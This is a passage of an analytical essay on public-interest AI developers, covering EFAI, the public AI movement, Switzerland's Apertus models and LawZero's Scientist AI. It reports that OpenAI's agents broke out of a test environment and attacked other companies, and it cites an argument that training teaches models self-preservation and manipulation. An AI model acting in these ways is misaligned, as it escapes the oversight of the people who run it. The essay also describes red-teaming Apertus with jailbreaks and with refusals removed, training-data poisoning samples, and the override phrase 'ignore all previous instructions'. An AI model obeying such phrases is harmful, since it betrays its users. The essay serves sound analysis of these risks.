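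CFG's strongest safety proposal is that the laboratory's mission should centre on understanding how models work, making them robust and keeping people in control of them. It presents this partly as good business, citing a Deloitte figure that adoption rates are 26% higher for trustworthy AI systems. If that is true, companies also have a reason to build reliable systems, and a non-profit's distinctive contribution would be research on risks that customers don't notice. None of EFAI's announced subjects is specifically about such risks, though its managers could add some that are.

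The planned spin-off companies do the most to weaken the protection from revenue pressure. The Élysée wants EFAI to lead to a new generation of European start-ups, and in the Franco-German plan the laboratory would hand over its most promising projects once "private capital can take over". A discovery would spend its early years in a non-profit, then move to a company with investors at about the time someone has to decide whether it is safe to sell. Revenue pressure might also affect the laboratory itself. EFAI researchers who hope to found the company that sells their work would be in much the same position as Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in 2017, when the prospect of shares in OpenAI weakened their caution.

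EFAI's owners could do something about this through the licences, which they have yet to write. They could require start-ups to accept outside safety tests before a release, or keep the right to withdraw a licence after a serious warning. Either condition would make the start-ups less attractive to investors, so the seven governments would have to choose between stricter safety conditions and start-ups that can raise money, both of which they want from the laboratory. The conditions would also work only for results that EFAI has not published, since anyone can use a published method.

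## The movement for public AI

The founders of EFAI plan to pay for research and leave products to start-ups. Advocates of public AI want governments to go further and run AI services that anyone can use, as they already run libraries, postal services and broadcasters. They call this a public option, meaning a state service offered alongside commercial ones that people are free to use or ignore.

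The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for public AI, credits the term to Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In 2023 the two, both affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that AI will affect the public so much that it "should also be developed by the public" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier says he wants a public option "not to replace corporate AI but to serve as a counterbalance".

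### What a public option would include

The Public AI Network sets three conditions for public AI: everyone must be able to use the service free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over it, and its funding must keep it available permanently. The network would accept projects ranging from shared computers and datasets that help small developers to a complete public chatbot.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) goes further, proposing that the US government own data centres, train its own models and hire the people to do it. Ganesh Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US university research centre, and Alex Pascal worked on policy at the White House. They also want the kind of rules that governments apply to utilities. The law once stopped railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried, and a similar rule could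 stop a cloud-computing company from also developing models.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, is warier of the state. In its 2024 paper on public AI, Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman propose a network of public, civic and commercial projects that neither big technology companies nor national governments could control. They list relying too heavily on government money as one of the main risks.

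Few projects meet all these demands, so *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski et al., 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, ranks systems by how public they are. The ranking depends on whether people can freely use and inspect a system, whether it serves a public purpose, and whether the public controls it. The lowest of the six levels includes PyTorch, a free programming tool that Meta released. Publicly funded supercomputers are at the third level. OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is at the fifth because its data and code are open but its developers trained it on Google's computers. Alia, a Spanish model trained on a public supercomputer, is at the sixth.

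The levels measure independence from companies better than caution. If the Allen Institute moved its training to a public supercomputer, OLMo would rise a level even if its developers tested it no more carefully.

### How much of the case is about safety?

Advocates of public AI are mainly concerned with access to AI, democratic control and the power of a few large companies. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) point out in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* that Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two-thirds of the market for the cloud computing that AI developers need. When advocates write about safety, they mostly mean harms from AI products already in use.

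| Advocates | Main reasons for public AI | Harms they name |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI Network | Universal access, public control, support for local languages | Misinformation, biased decisions, job losses, misuse of personal data |
| Mozilla | Useful projects that the market neglects | Neglect of underserved communities |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | National security, independence from a few companies | Loss of privacy, hacking, election interference, catastrophe |
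| Sieker and colleagues | Openness, less dependence on dominant companies | Disinformation, biased algorithms, environmental damage |
| Sanders and colleagues | Democratic control of AI | Misinformation and propaganda in elections |

Mozilla's case for public AI shows that a public option may have little to do with delaying releases. Future of Good's *‘Activist’ tech company Mozilla to push for public AI infrastructure* lists some projects that Mozilla thinks lack resources, such as using AI to detect illegal mining and to match cancer patients with clinical trials. A public developer could do this work well and still release its models as fast as any company.

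Sitaraman and Pascal make the clearest argument about caution in the last of their four reasons for public AI. They call AI safety a public good, which means that everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so companies invest too little in it. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, they would rather public employees encountered it first. They argue that companies would probably release it "without sufficient testing or controls", while the government could study it in a closed, classified facility and has long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

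Sitaraman and Pascal's evidence that companies neglect safety includes the worried employees who left to found rivals such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Those departures are evidence of conflict over safety, but the people who left also took money from investors. Sitaraman and Pascal's case for a secure facility is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment. But they also expect Congress and the media to hold a public developer to account, and reporters would find it hard to scrutinise a classified laboratory.

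These advocates also want speed. Sitaraman and Pascal begin from the view that the United States must stay at the cutting edge of AI to compete with China. They call for a "sprint to build public AI" and cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as examples of what government can do. People remember all three for delivering quickly, and lawmakers who funded a similar AI project would expect the same.

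The Public AI Network criticises regulation because it lets societies "press on the brakes" but not steer or accelerate. It hopes that trustworthy AI will spread faster. It says public accountability might lead developers to leave out harmful features, for example by limiting what a model can do for disinformation campaigns. This is caution about what to build rather than whether to delay building it.

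Two of the movement's aims could make caution harder. The Public AI Network wants services to be permanent so that people can safely build on them. If schools and hospitals relied on a public model, its operator would be reluctant to withdraw it after discovering a danger. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model, with published weights, training data and code, to stay close to the best commercial models. As with EUROPA's model, nobody could recall it after its release.

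A developer can quickly lose control of a model once it releases the weights, as DeepSeek did with its Chinese model R1. Sieker and colleagues report that people shared more than 500 modified versions within a week. Perplexity, an American company, made a version without R1's censorship. Most readers will welcome that change, but others can use the same freedom to remove safeguards against helping criminals.

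Sieker and colleagues would reply that this worry assumes AI is on its way to superintelligence. They want public developers to stay out of the race between commercial laboratories, treat AI as a "normal technology", and build small models that use less energy. If they are right about the technology, the danger from open release is limited. Yet they also want an open model near the frontier, and its developers would have to keep pace with the commercial laboratories.

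### Would governments misuse public models?

A government that runs a popular AI service could use it to watch people or to shape what they read. Advocates of public AI acknowledge this risk. Sitaraman and Pascal mention the US government's surveillance of civil-rights leaders and its bulk collection of data, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, accept that public bodies can become corrupt, but say that elections give people some control over them.

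This answer works only where voters can remove the government. The Public AI Network's list of public models includes Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, where they cannot. Even in a democracy, an election is an imprecise way to object to how a chatbot answers questions about a minister. The network's example of the BBC suggests that a charter would be a better protection, because it puts some distance between the service and the politicians who fund it. But that distance makes it harder for voters to hold the service to account. Schneier's essay argues that public AI needs "competent and faithful administration", which no charter can guarantee.

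### Can a public service raise commercial standards?

Some advocates think a public option would make companies more careful even if most people never used it. Schneier expects it to "set an implicit standard that private services must surpass to compete". The Public AI Network thinks public developers could work out good safety practices while companies cut corners, and that companies would then adopt those practices or governments would require them.

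For competition to have this effect, the public service would have to be more careful than the companies, and customers would have to notice and value the difference. The service would also have to be good enough that companies feared losing those customers to it. These conditions might hold for privacy. If a public chatbot never passed conversations to advertisers, some people would switch to it, and a company might match the promise to win them back.

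Bias is harder, because the buyer is often not the victim. A bank chooses the AI system that assesses loan applications, and the applicants the system wrongly rejects have no say. Catastrophic risk is harder still. If a public laboratory spent three months checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the whole world would benefit, but the laboratory's customers would mainly notice the delay. Rivals would therefore have little commercial reason to run the same check.

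Competition on price could even reduce safety. The Public AI Network wants public services to set a floor for quality and offer a low price that companies must compete with. In a hypothetical example, a company charges $20 a month, spends $15 on running its model and $2 on safety, and keeps $3. If it has to match a public service of similar quality that costs $16, it loses $1 a month on each customer until it cuts something. Customers would notice slower answers sooner than less safety testing. The network itself warns that safety may be among the first things to go when companies "tighten their belts", and points to technology companies that have already cut their AI ethics teams.

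A public option could also add to the race. Sitaraman and Pascal welcome more competition because they think dominant companies stop innovating. In the race model, a newcomer raises the chance of disaster if it behaves like the other developers, and has no effect if it is cautious but trails them.

The advocates' historical examples offer limited support. The Public AI Network praises the BBC for reliable news, but British law also requires commercial broadcasters to be accurate and impartial, so the BBC's example cannot fully explain their standards. OpenAI tightened its security in 2026 after its own agents attacked other companies, not because a public competitor had done better. Sieker and colleagues think reshaping the market may be "too ambitious or unrealistic" when a few companies hold so much power, and would settle for making public bodies less dependent on those companies.

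Using public developers to influence regulation looks more promising. A company can tell lawmakers that a safety test is impractical, and few of them can judge the claim. If a public laboratory had run the test on a model of similar power, regulators would know what it cost and how long it took, and they could require everyone to run it. This would work for catastrophic risks because it does not depend on customers. It would require a government willing to regulate and a public laboratory that has, or can at least access, models close to the frontier.

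Governments also have influence as customers. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if public agencies could build AI systems themselves, their suppliers would have to offer better terms. Their concern is price and punctuality, but an agency could use the same leverage to insist on safety tests. Governments could also attach conditions to the computing time they give away, as Sieker and colleagues recommend. However, the European Commission mentioned no safety tests when it announced EUROPA's prize.

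Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (June 2026) presented public AI as a more promising way to influence AI companies than US Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take shares in them. The objection to the plan is that the government would adopt policies to protect its investment. The OpenAI Foundation's shares create the same conflict of interest. A public option avoids this conflict as long as it does not depend on sales. But the Public AI Network suggests that public services could charge fees to cover their costs, and one of the institutions it uses as a model is the US Postal Service, which covers its costs mostly from postage. A service that relied on such fees would lose money when it delayed a release.

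### What exists so far

Governments had funded several public models by 2024, including GPT-SW3 in Sweden and SEA-LION in Singapore. The Public AI Network found no public service that ran such models for ordinary users the way ChatGPT runs OpenAI's models. It explained that public developers without enough computers of their own had to publish their models for others to run. Commercial hosts then earned money from the models while the developers still depended on grants.

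The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that opened in September 2025, is an attempt to fill this gap. It runs models built by public institutions and lets people use them through a website. The models include SEA-LION and Apertus, the Swiss model the movement treats as its chief example. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, and it costs money each time. Partners donated the computing power for the launch, so the service can grow only as far as its donors allow. It would need several million users to reach 1% of OpenAI's number.

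The utility gives people access to public models but does not train them, so it currently has little influence over how carefully their developers work. It can refuse to run a model it considers unsafe, but anyone else can still download the weights and run it.

Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, instead funds open datasets, tools and other projects in the public interest, and does not try to build a frontier model. The French government, charitable foundations and companies including Google backed it with an initial $400 million, and its founders aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. OpenAI raised almost 50 times that five-year target in March 2026 alone. Current AI's sponsors do not need a return from it, but other organizations decide when to release the most dangerous models.

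American programmes are also small and depend on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal note that the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time, relies on donations from the dominant AI companies. The US Department of Energy's plan for AI in science and security had a budget request of $455 million. Governments elsewhere are investing too, and a later study by Sitaraman and Karun Parek compares programmes in nine countries. Sitaraman's *Public Options* lists the trade-offs between them as state capacity, dependence on companies, competition, national security and equity, but does not include whether a programme would hold back a dangerous model.

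Critics doubt that governments can keep up. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, says that papers calling for public AI rest on ideas "six months out of date", which is a long time in AI. He works in the AI infrastructure business, so he has a stake in the question, but the high cost of AI supports his doubts. A media expert interviewed in the World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) says that governments usually build infrastructure where companies leave a gap, whereas a full public AI system would be like a second railway network beside the existing one. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would concentrate on work that companies neglect, such as safety research. That would cost less than building a rival to ChatGPT, but it would also put less competitive pressure on companies.

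Schneier and Sanders have proposed that the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them, which would avoid the cost of catching up. According to AInauten's *If the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US should nationalize them*, they argue that investors have pushed aside both companies' founding mission. A takeover would remove commercial rivals from the race instead of adding a public one, and in the race model it is having fewer rivals that gives a leader more room for safety. But markets had not rejected either company by the time of Anthropic's listing in late 2026. A government that bought a failing AI company would also want its money back, unless it decided from the start to run the company without regard to sales.

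## Switzerland's Apertus models

Advocates of public AI treat Apertus as their chief example because public institutions led its development throughout. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, ran the project, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano supplied the computers. They released the first models in September 2025 and a second version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. The developers had no investors to repay and did not depend on sales, so they fit the definition of a public-interest developer well. Unlike EFAI, they also have finished models that others can evaluate.

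Most of the public support came as computing time. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, reports more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, though this also covered models for other fields. Funding also came from the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and from commercial partners, chiefly the telecoms company Swisscom. EPFL gave no sum in francs. At €2 per GPU-hour, the price assumed earlier for EFAI, the computing time would be worth about €20 million, not counting salaries.

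The first release had two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. EFAI's planned allowance would provide that many in about three weeks, and a commercial cluster of 200,000 processors could do so in 30 hours. The run used about 6.7 × 10²⁴ computing operations, a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in one proposal for regulating frontier AI.

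It also stayed below a lower threshold in the EU's AI Act, which normally requires developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to test their model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Swiss team was therefore fairly free to choose how much testing for danger to do.

### Leaving out text that its owners had withdrawn

Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages. Most of the text came from copies of the web made between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI developers not to copy their sites, but they may add that request years after the pages were copied. Developers who respect the file usually check it only when copying, so a later request doesn't affect copies they already have.

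The Swiss team applied websites' opt-outs from AI crawling retroactively, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus*, the technical report on the first version. They listed the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text, and collected each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted all text from that site, including copies made before the block. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest.

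The filter has gaps. The team kept text from sites whose file it could not reach and from smaller sites it did not check. The filter also worked site by site, so articles from a newspaper that had opted out could remain in the data if another site had reprinted them. Even so, the team deleted text it already held, which a company racing its competitors would have an obvious reason to keep.

The makers gave up more in the next stage, when they trained the models on example conversations to make them useful as assistants. They used only collections whose licences allowed commercial reuse. In an experiment with the smaller model, this rule lowered the average score by about 6% on 13 tests and by about 4% on a set of multilingual tests. The score on one strictly marked test of general knowledge fell from 51% to 25%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the trade-off "necessary for responsible open-source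 model development".

This is the best evidence in the project that a developer without revenue pressure will accept a worse product for the sake of a principle. The principle mostly benefits authors and website owners, but it also benefits some customers, because a bank or a ministry may prefer a model whose training data is legally clean. Swisscom offered Apertus to its business customers on launch day, so the legal care was also a minor selling point.

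The team removed only some kinds of personal data from the text. It searched for email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank-account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers, but this method does not catch names, home addresses or phone numbers. The team left code and mathematical text unchanged because the search raised too many false alarms there.

Another filter removed the 5% of documents rated most toxic by a classifier in each of nine languages. The classifier scored documents for prejudice about race, gender, religion or disability, and for violence and abuse. It was not designed to find instructions for making weapons, which matters for the safety of the open models.

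### Training against memorisation

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it better predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If the same passage appears many times in the training data, the model may learn to reproduce it, including any private information or copyrighted text it contains.

To prevent this, the makers used a technique called Goldfish loss, which other researchers had published in 2024. It leaves a small share of tokens out of the lesson. The training procedure tries to minimise

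L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives the correct token, xᵢ, after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the procedure skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary formula. For Apertus, the procedure skipped about one token in 50.

The technique uses a fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to skip the next one, so an identical passage has the same gaps every time. If it skipped tokens at random, the model would learn the missing ones the next time it trained on the passage. A passage of 500 tokens has about 10 gaps. At each gap, the model has to rely on its general knowledge of the language, and a wrong guess will usually lead it away from the original wording.

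The team tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and measured how closely the continuation matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even passages planted 128 times scored only about 0.18 on average, about the same as passages that were not in the training data.

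The technique failed on 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, which scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works that are widely copied online, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Online copies often differ slightly, for example in their line breaks, and a single changed token can change which tokens the procedure skips. The model can then learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Popular song lyrics and widely reprinted articles would presumably have the same weakness.

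Companies also have a reason to prevent memorisation, since reciting a novel could bring a lawsuit, and skipping 2% of tokens has little downside. A company would be less likely to copy the team's decision to plant a small amount of deliberately corrupted text in its main model's training data. The team published this text along with the model, and researchers can use them to study how attackers might tamper with an AI system through its training data.

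### The Swiss AI Charter

The makers wanted answers to questions about politics, morality or culture to reflect Swiss values, so they wrote the Swiss AI Charter. Its 11 articles fill a little over two pages and cover topics such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and admitting uncertainty. Some are distinctly Swiss, such as the seventh, under which the AI should seek consensus and prefer local solutions. The tenth requires humans to keep ultimate control and rules out any tendency towards self-preservation or power-seeking.

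Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the Charter as a marking guide:

1. An AI model sorted a large collection of questions into those with a correct answer and those whose answer depends on a person's ideology. With some additions from other collections, this gave 72,698 contested questions.
2. Five other AI models and an early version of Apertus wrote answers to them.
3. An AI judge read the Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9.
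4. Further training made Apertus more likely to give answers that ranked high compared with its own earlier ones.

The judge that interpreted the Swiss Charter in each case was Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sorting in the first step matched people's judgement only 73% of the time, although the people themselves agreed unanimously on just 52% of the questions.

Apertus's developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow the Charter's principles. Among those who had an opinion, 97% agreed on average, and 91% of all answers on preventing harm were "always" or "definitely yes". The high figures are not surprising, since few people would oppose accuracy or courtesy. The survey did not ask whether Apertus followed the principles in its answers.

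This step gives little support to the argument that public-interest developers are more careful. The general method, in which an AI system judges answers against a written set of principles, comes from Anthropic, a company competing in the AI race. The Swiss contribution was to ask residents about the principles. The developers also plan to let other institutions and the public help revise them.

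### How capable was the first version?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of their results for the 70-billion-parameter model. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open like Apertus, while only the weights are open for Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except in the two rows on harmful requests.

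| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| Knowledge about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 67.4 | 76.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
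| Harmful requests fulfilled (HarmBench) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
| The same, for direct requests only | 10.3 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 11.6 |

Apertus performed well behind the best open-weight models and sometimes behind OLMo 2, which has fewer than half as many parameters. It did better on languages, beating Llama 3.3 at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. Its makers attribute its weak results in mathematics and programming partly to the lack of a kind of training that most rivals had received. The strict rules on licences probably hurt its performance too.

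Another cause was haste. The larger model may have learned too slowly because the team set an important training parameter too low. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the "tight schedule of the project" left too little time to find a better value. They do not explain the schedule, but the launch came just before the Swiss AI Weeks, a series of events built around the new model. The team was under time pressure even though it had no customers.

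Apertus's safety scores are middling. It complied with about 10% of direct requests for something harmful, a much better result than Llama's. It complied with 36% of harmful requests that used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. EuroLLM 22B, another fully open European model, complied with under 9% of the same jailbreaks, so a fully open model can have a much lower rate. The Swiss team chose not to work on jailbreak resistance because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards by further training. Determined attackers can do this, but most users will never retrain a model, and better refusals would have made a difference for them.

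### Which dangers did the makers test for?

The team judged the ordinary safety tests insufficient and added a round of manual testing before the release. The most serious part concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Before this testing, the testers switched off or got round the model's refusals, since a malicious user could do the same.

The testers first checked whether Apertus would give useful instructions for making such a weapon from household materials. It produced fragments that might convince a member of the public, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than easily found sources. The testers then showed it procedures that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what would result. In every language they tried, Apertus did not recognise that any of the procedures might produce a weapon, and gave only general safety warnings.

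The makers concluded that they had sufficiently reduced the risk. The GPQA result supports that conclusion. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and a model that scores 31% knows little graduate-level science. The second test is only partly reassuring, because a model that cannot recognise a weapon also cannot be relied on to refuse to help with one.

The other manual tests covered military tactics, disinformation in languages with few speakers, medical misinformation and claims about private individuals. Apertus usually did not confirm false medical beliefs, but it was less reliable in less common languages. Its makers wrote that this needed more systematic work but decided not to delay the release, partly because other open models did worse.

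Their list contains no test of whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, pursue a goal on its own over a long period, or speed up AI research. Such tests would probably have found little in a model this weak at programming. HarmBench includes requests for help with cybercrime, but it measures whether a model complies, not how much damage its help could do. The account of the manual tests omits how many questions about weapons were asked and how many people asked them, so outsiders cannot repeat these tests as easily as the rest of the work.

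Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they found nothing "that would have warranted the delay of the model release". They had at least considered a delay, as supporters of public-interest developers would hope. But they set no advance threshold of the kind Anthropic's safety policy had used, so it is hard to tell how bad a result would have had to be to justify one. Waiting would also have achieved very little, since people could already download several more capable models.

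### What version 1.5 changed

CSCS and the two universities released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They continued training the first version's models, the smaller on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. If each new token took as much computing as each old one, the larger model's total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the AI Act's threshold.

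The new models can process images and audio as well as text, and reason better and follow instructions more closely than the first version (CSCS, 2026). They can also work with four times as much text at once. The developers trained them to use external software tools, and CSCS offers Swiss academics a service for building AI agents with them. A model that operates other software can do more damage than one that only writes, so tests for cyberattacks matter more for this version than for the first.

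The Swiss AI Initiative released the new models before it published the full test results. On the download page for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it promised a technical report with benchmark results "in the coming weeks". Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) published that report, *Apertus 1.5*, in October. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish their safety reports on the day they release a model. Nothing suggests that the Swiss team skipped any tests, but for more than two months people could use the models without the full results, which the project's promise of openness had led them to expect.

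The first version disappointed many users. Ibrahim (2026) reports that some called it "unusable" and complained that it could not answer basic questions. These complaints are impressions, not measurements, but they fit the makers' own figures. Ibrahim finds that version 1.5 is closing the gap with its rivals, although weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for Apertus to compete. A year after the launch, people had downloaded the models more than four million times from Hugging Face, but this overstates the number of users because one person or program can download a model repeatedly.

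Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its known users suit that aim because they want control over their data more than they want the most capable model. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament.

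In the race model, a trailing developer that does not mind losing puts no pressure on the leaders. Apertus's developers fit that description and have not made the race more dangerous, but their willingness to lose cannot make the leading companies more careful.

### Can an open model be a cautious one?

The Swiss team cannot recall Apertus now that its weights are public. If someone found a dangerous ability in it, the team could only warn people and correct the next version.

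Later users can also undo the safety training, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues see keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data as the only lasting protection. They present their filters as a step in that direction, but the filters removed opted-out websites, some personal details and abusive language, and none targeted knowledge about weapons. Apertus seems harmless in this respect mainly because it is not very good at science, and its makers are working to make it more capable.

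They reply that openness is itself a safety measure. Anyone can examine the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for problems at every stage of its development. EPFL contrasts this with models whose developers reveal only selected parts. The team set up a public page for reporting harmful answers, and Jaggi says that version 1.5 includes improvements based on feedback from the first release.

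The reply is convincing for many kinds of harm. A publisher can check whether its articles are in the training data, and a researcher who finds a prejudice in the model's answers can trace it to its source. Users of a closed model have to take the company's word on such matters. Public inspection works less well for dangerous abilities, because whoever discovers one may want to use it. A small group of outside experts could instead look for those abilities before release, while the developers could still withhold the model.

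Openness also spreads methods. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that their changes to the model's design and training let small test models reach the same quality with 30–40% fewer tokens. Any company can now use those changes, including one with 50 times as many processors. The effect on the race is probably small, because commercial laboratories may already have similar techniques. Still, publishing a better method makes it harder to argue that the project only adds scrutiny.

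The makers have added one modest control. People who want to download version 1.5 must log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions, according to Hack Apertus, a Swiss series of programming events. This gives the makers some idea of who has the model, but it does not stop users from passing the files on. Anyone can also chat with the smaller model on Public AI's website without logging in.

Much of the responsibility for safe use therefore falls on the organisations that deploy Apertus. Its makers advise them to do so only after testing it thoroughly and adapting it to their own purpose. A canton with its own technical staff can do that. But many small organisations choose a public model because they lack the money or staff for this work, and they may take the name of a federal university as a sign that someone has already done it.

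CSCS expects to release "increasingly capable versions" over the coming years, all of them fully open. If one turned out to be dangerous, the makers would have to choose between keeping their central promise and protecting the public. The Swiss AI Charter doesn't settle that choice, because it governs only the model's answers. But it does tell the model to adopt a "presumption against actions leading to irreversible consequences" when values conflict. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the makers could reasonably apply the same rule to themselves.

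## LawZero and the UK AI Security Institute

Governments and donors can pay for safety work directly, as well as building models such as Apertus. LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, is trying to develop AI that has no goals of its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests developers' models but does not build its own.

### Who pays for LawZero?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. According to LawZero (2025), its non-profit status keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures" that could compromise safety. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that Bengio doubted whether commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original mission.

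Bengio also sees a pressure that has little to do with money. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* that Bengio thinks companies' leaders come to see their work as inherently good and avoid any thought that threatens this view of themselves. He calls this "motivated cognition" and says he was once guilty of it. A non-profit with what Bengio calls a "moral mission" could easily fall into the same habit.

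LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its funding had passed US$35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation added a grant, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, or about US$215 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. LawZero (2026) plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing facility in Canada. At €2 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 94 million GPU-hours, slightly less than EFAI hopes to receive every year.

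LawZero now depends on governments for most of its known funding, although it chose its legal form partly to avoid government pressure. Canada and Germany each provide about half of the new money, a larger share than Elon Musk gave OpenAI before he stopped funding it. Their ministers also want more than safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. LawZero has no product for them to press it to release, so these aims don't yet conflict with caution.

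LawZero hasn't ruled out selling a product. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes plans to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and perhaps eventually to build an alternative to ChatGPT. A LawZero executive said that if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place", a view that a company with investors could not easily take.

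Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, whose members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, are on an advisory council. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help decide whom to work with and how to prevent the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". The board has not yet publicly overruled him. LawZero has no shares to offer its staff, so they lack one of the reasons OpenAI's employees had for resisting their board in 2023.

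### How Scientist AI works

LawZero's research programme, Scientist AI, starts from an explanation of how today's chatbots acquire goals. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that the first stage can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second can teach it to influence people. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the developers never specified.

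The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. A chatbot instead calculates how likely different words are to come next.

Before training, LawZero would sort the data into facts and what it calls communication acts. Measurements and proven theorems count as facts, and almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something. If a minister says the economy will recover, the dataset records that the minister said so on that date, which is true even if the minister is wrong. An instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, so the Predictor should have no reason to obey it.

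The Predictor then has to explain these records. One possible explanation for the minister's remark is that the economy really will recover, and the training must always include the truth of a claim among the explanations it considers. The aim is to approximate

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, P₀ stands for the starting beliefs, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The formula gives the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after combining those beliefs with all the evidence. Nobody can calculate this exactly for every possible statement, so a neural network learns to estimate it.

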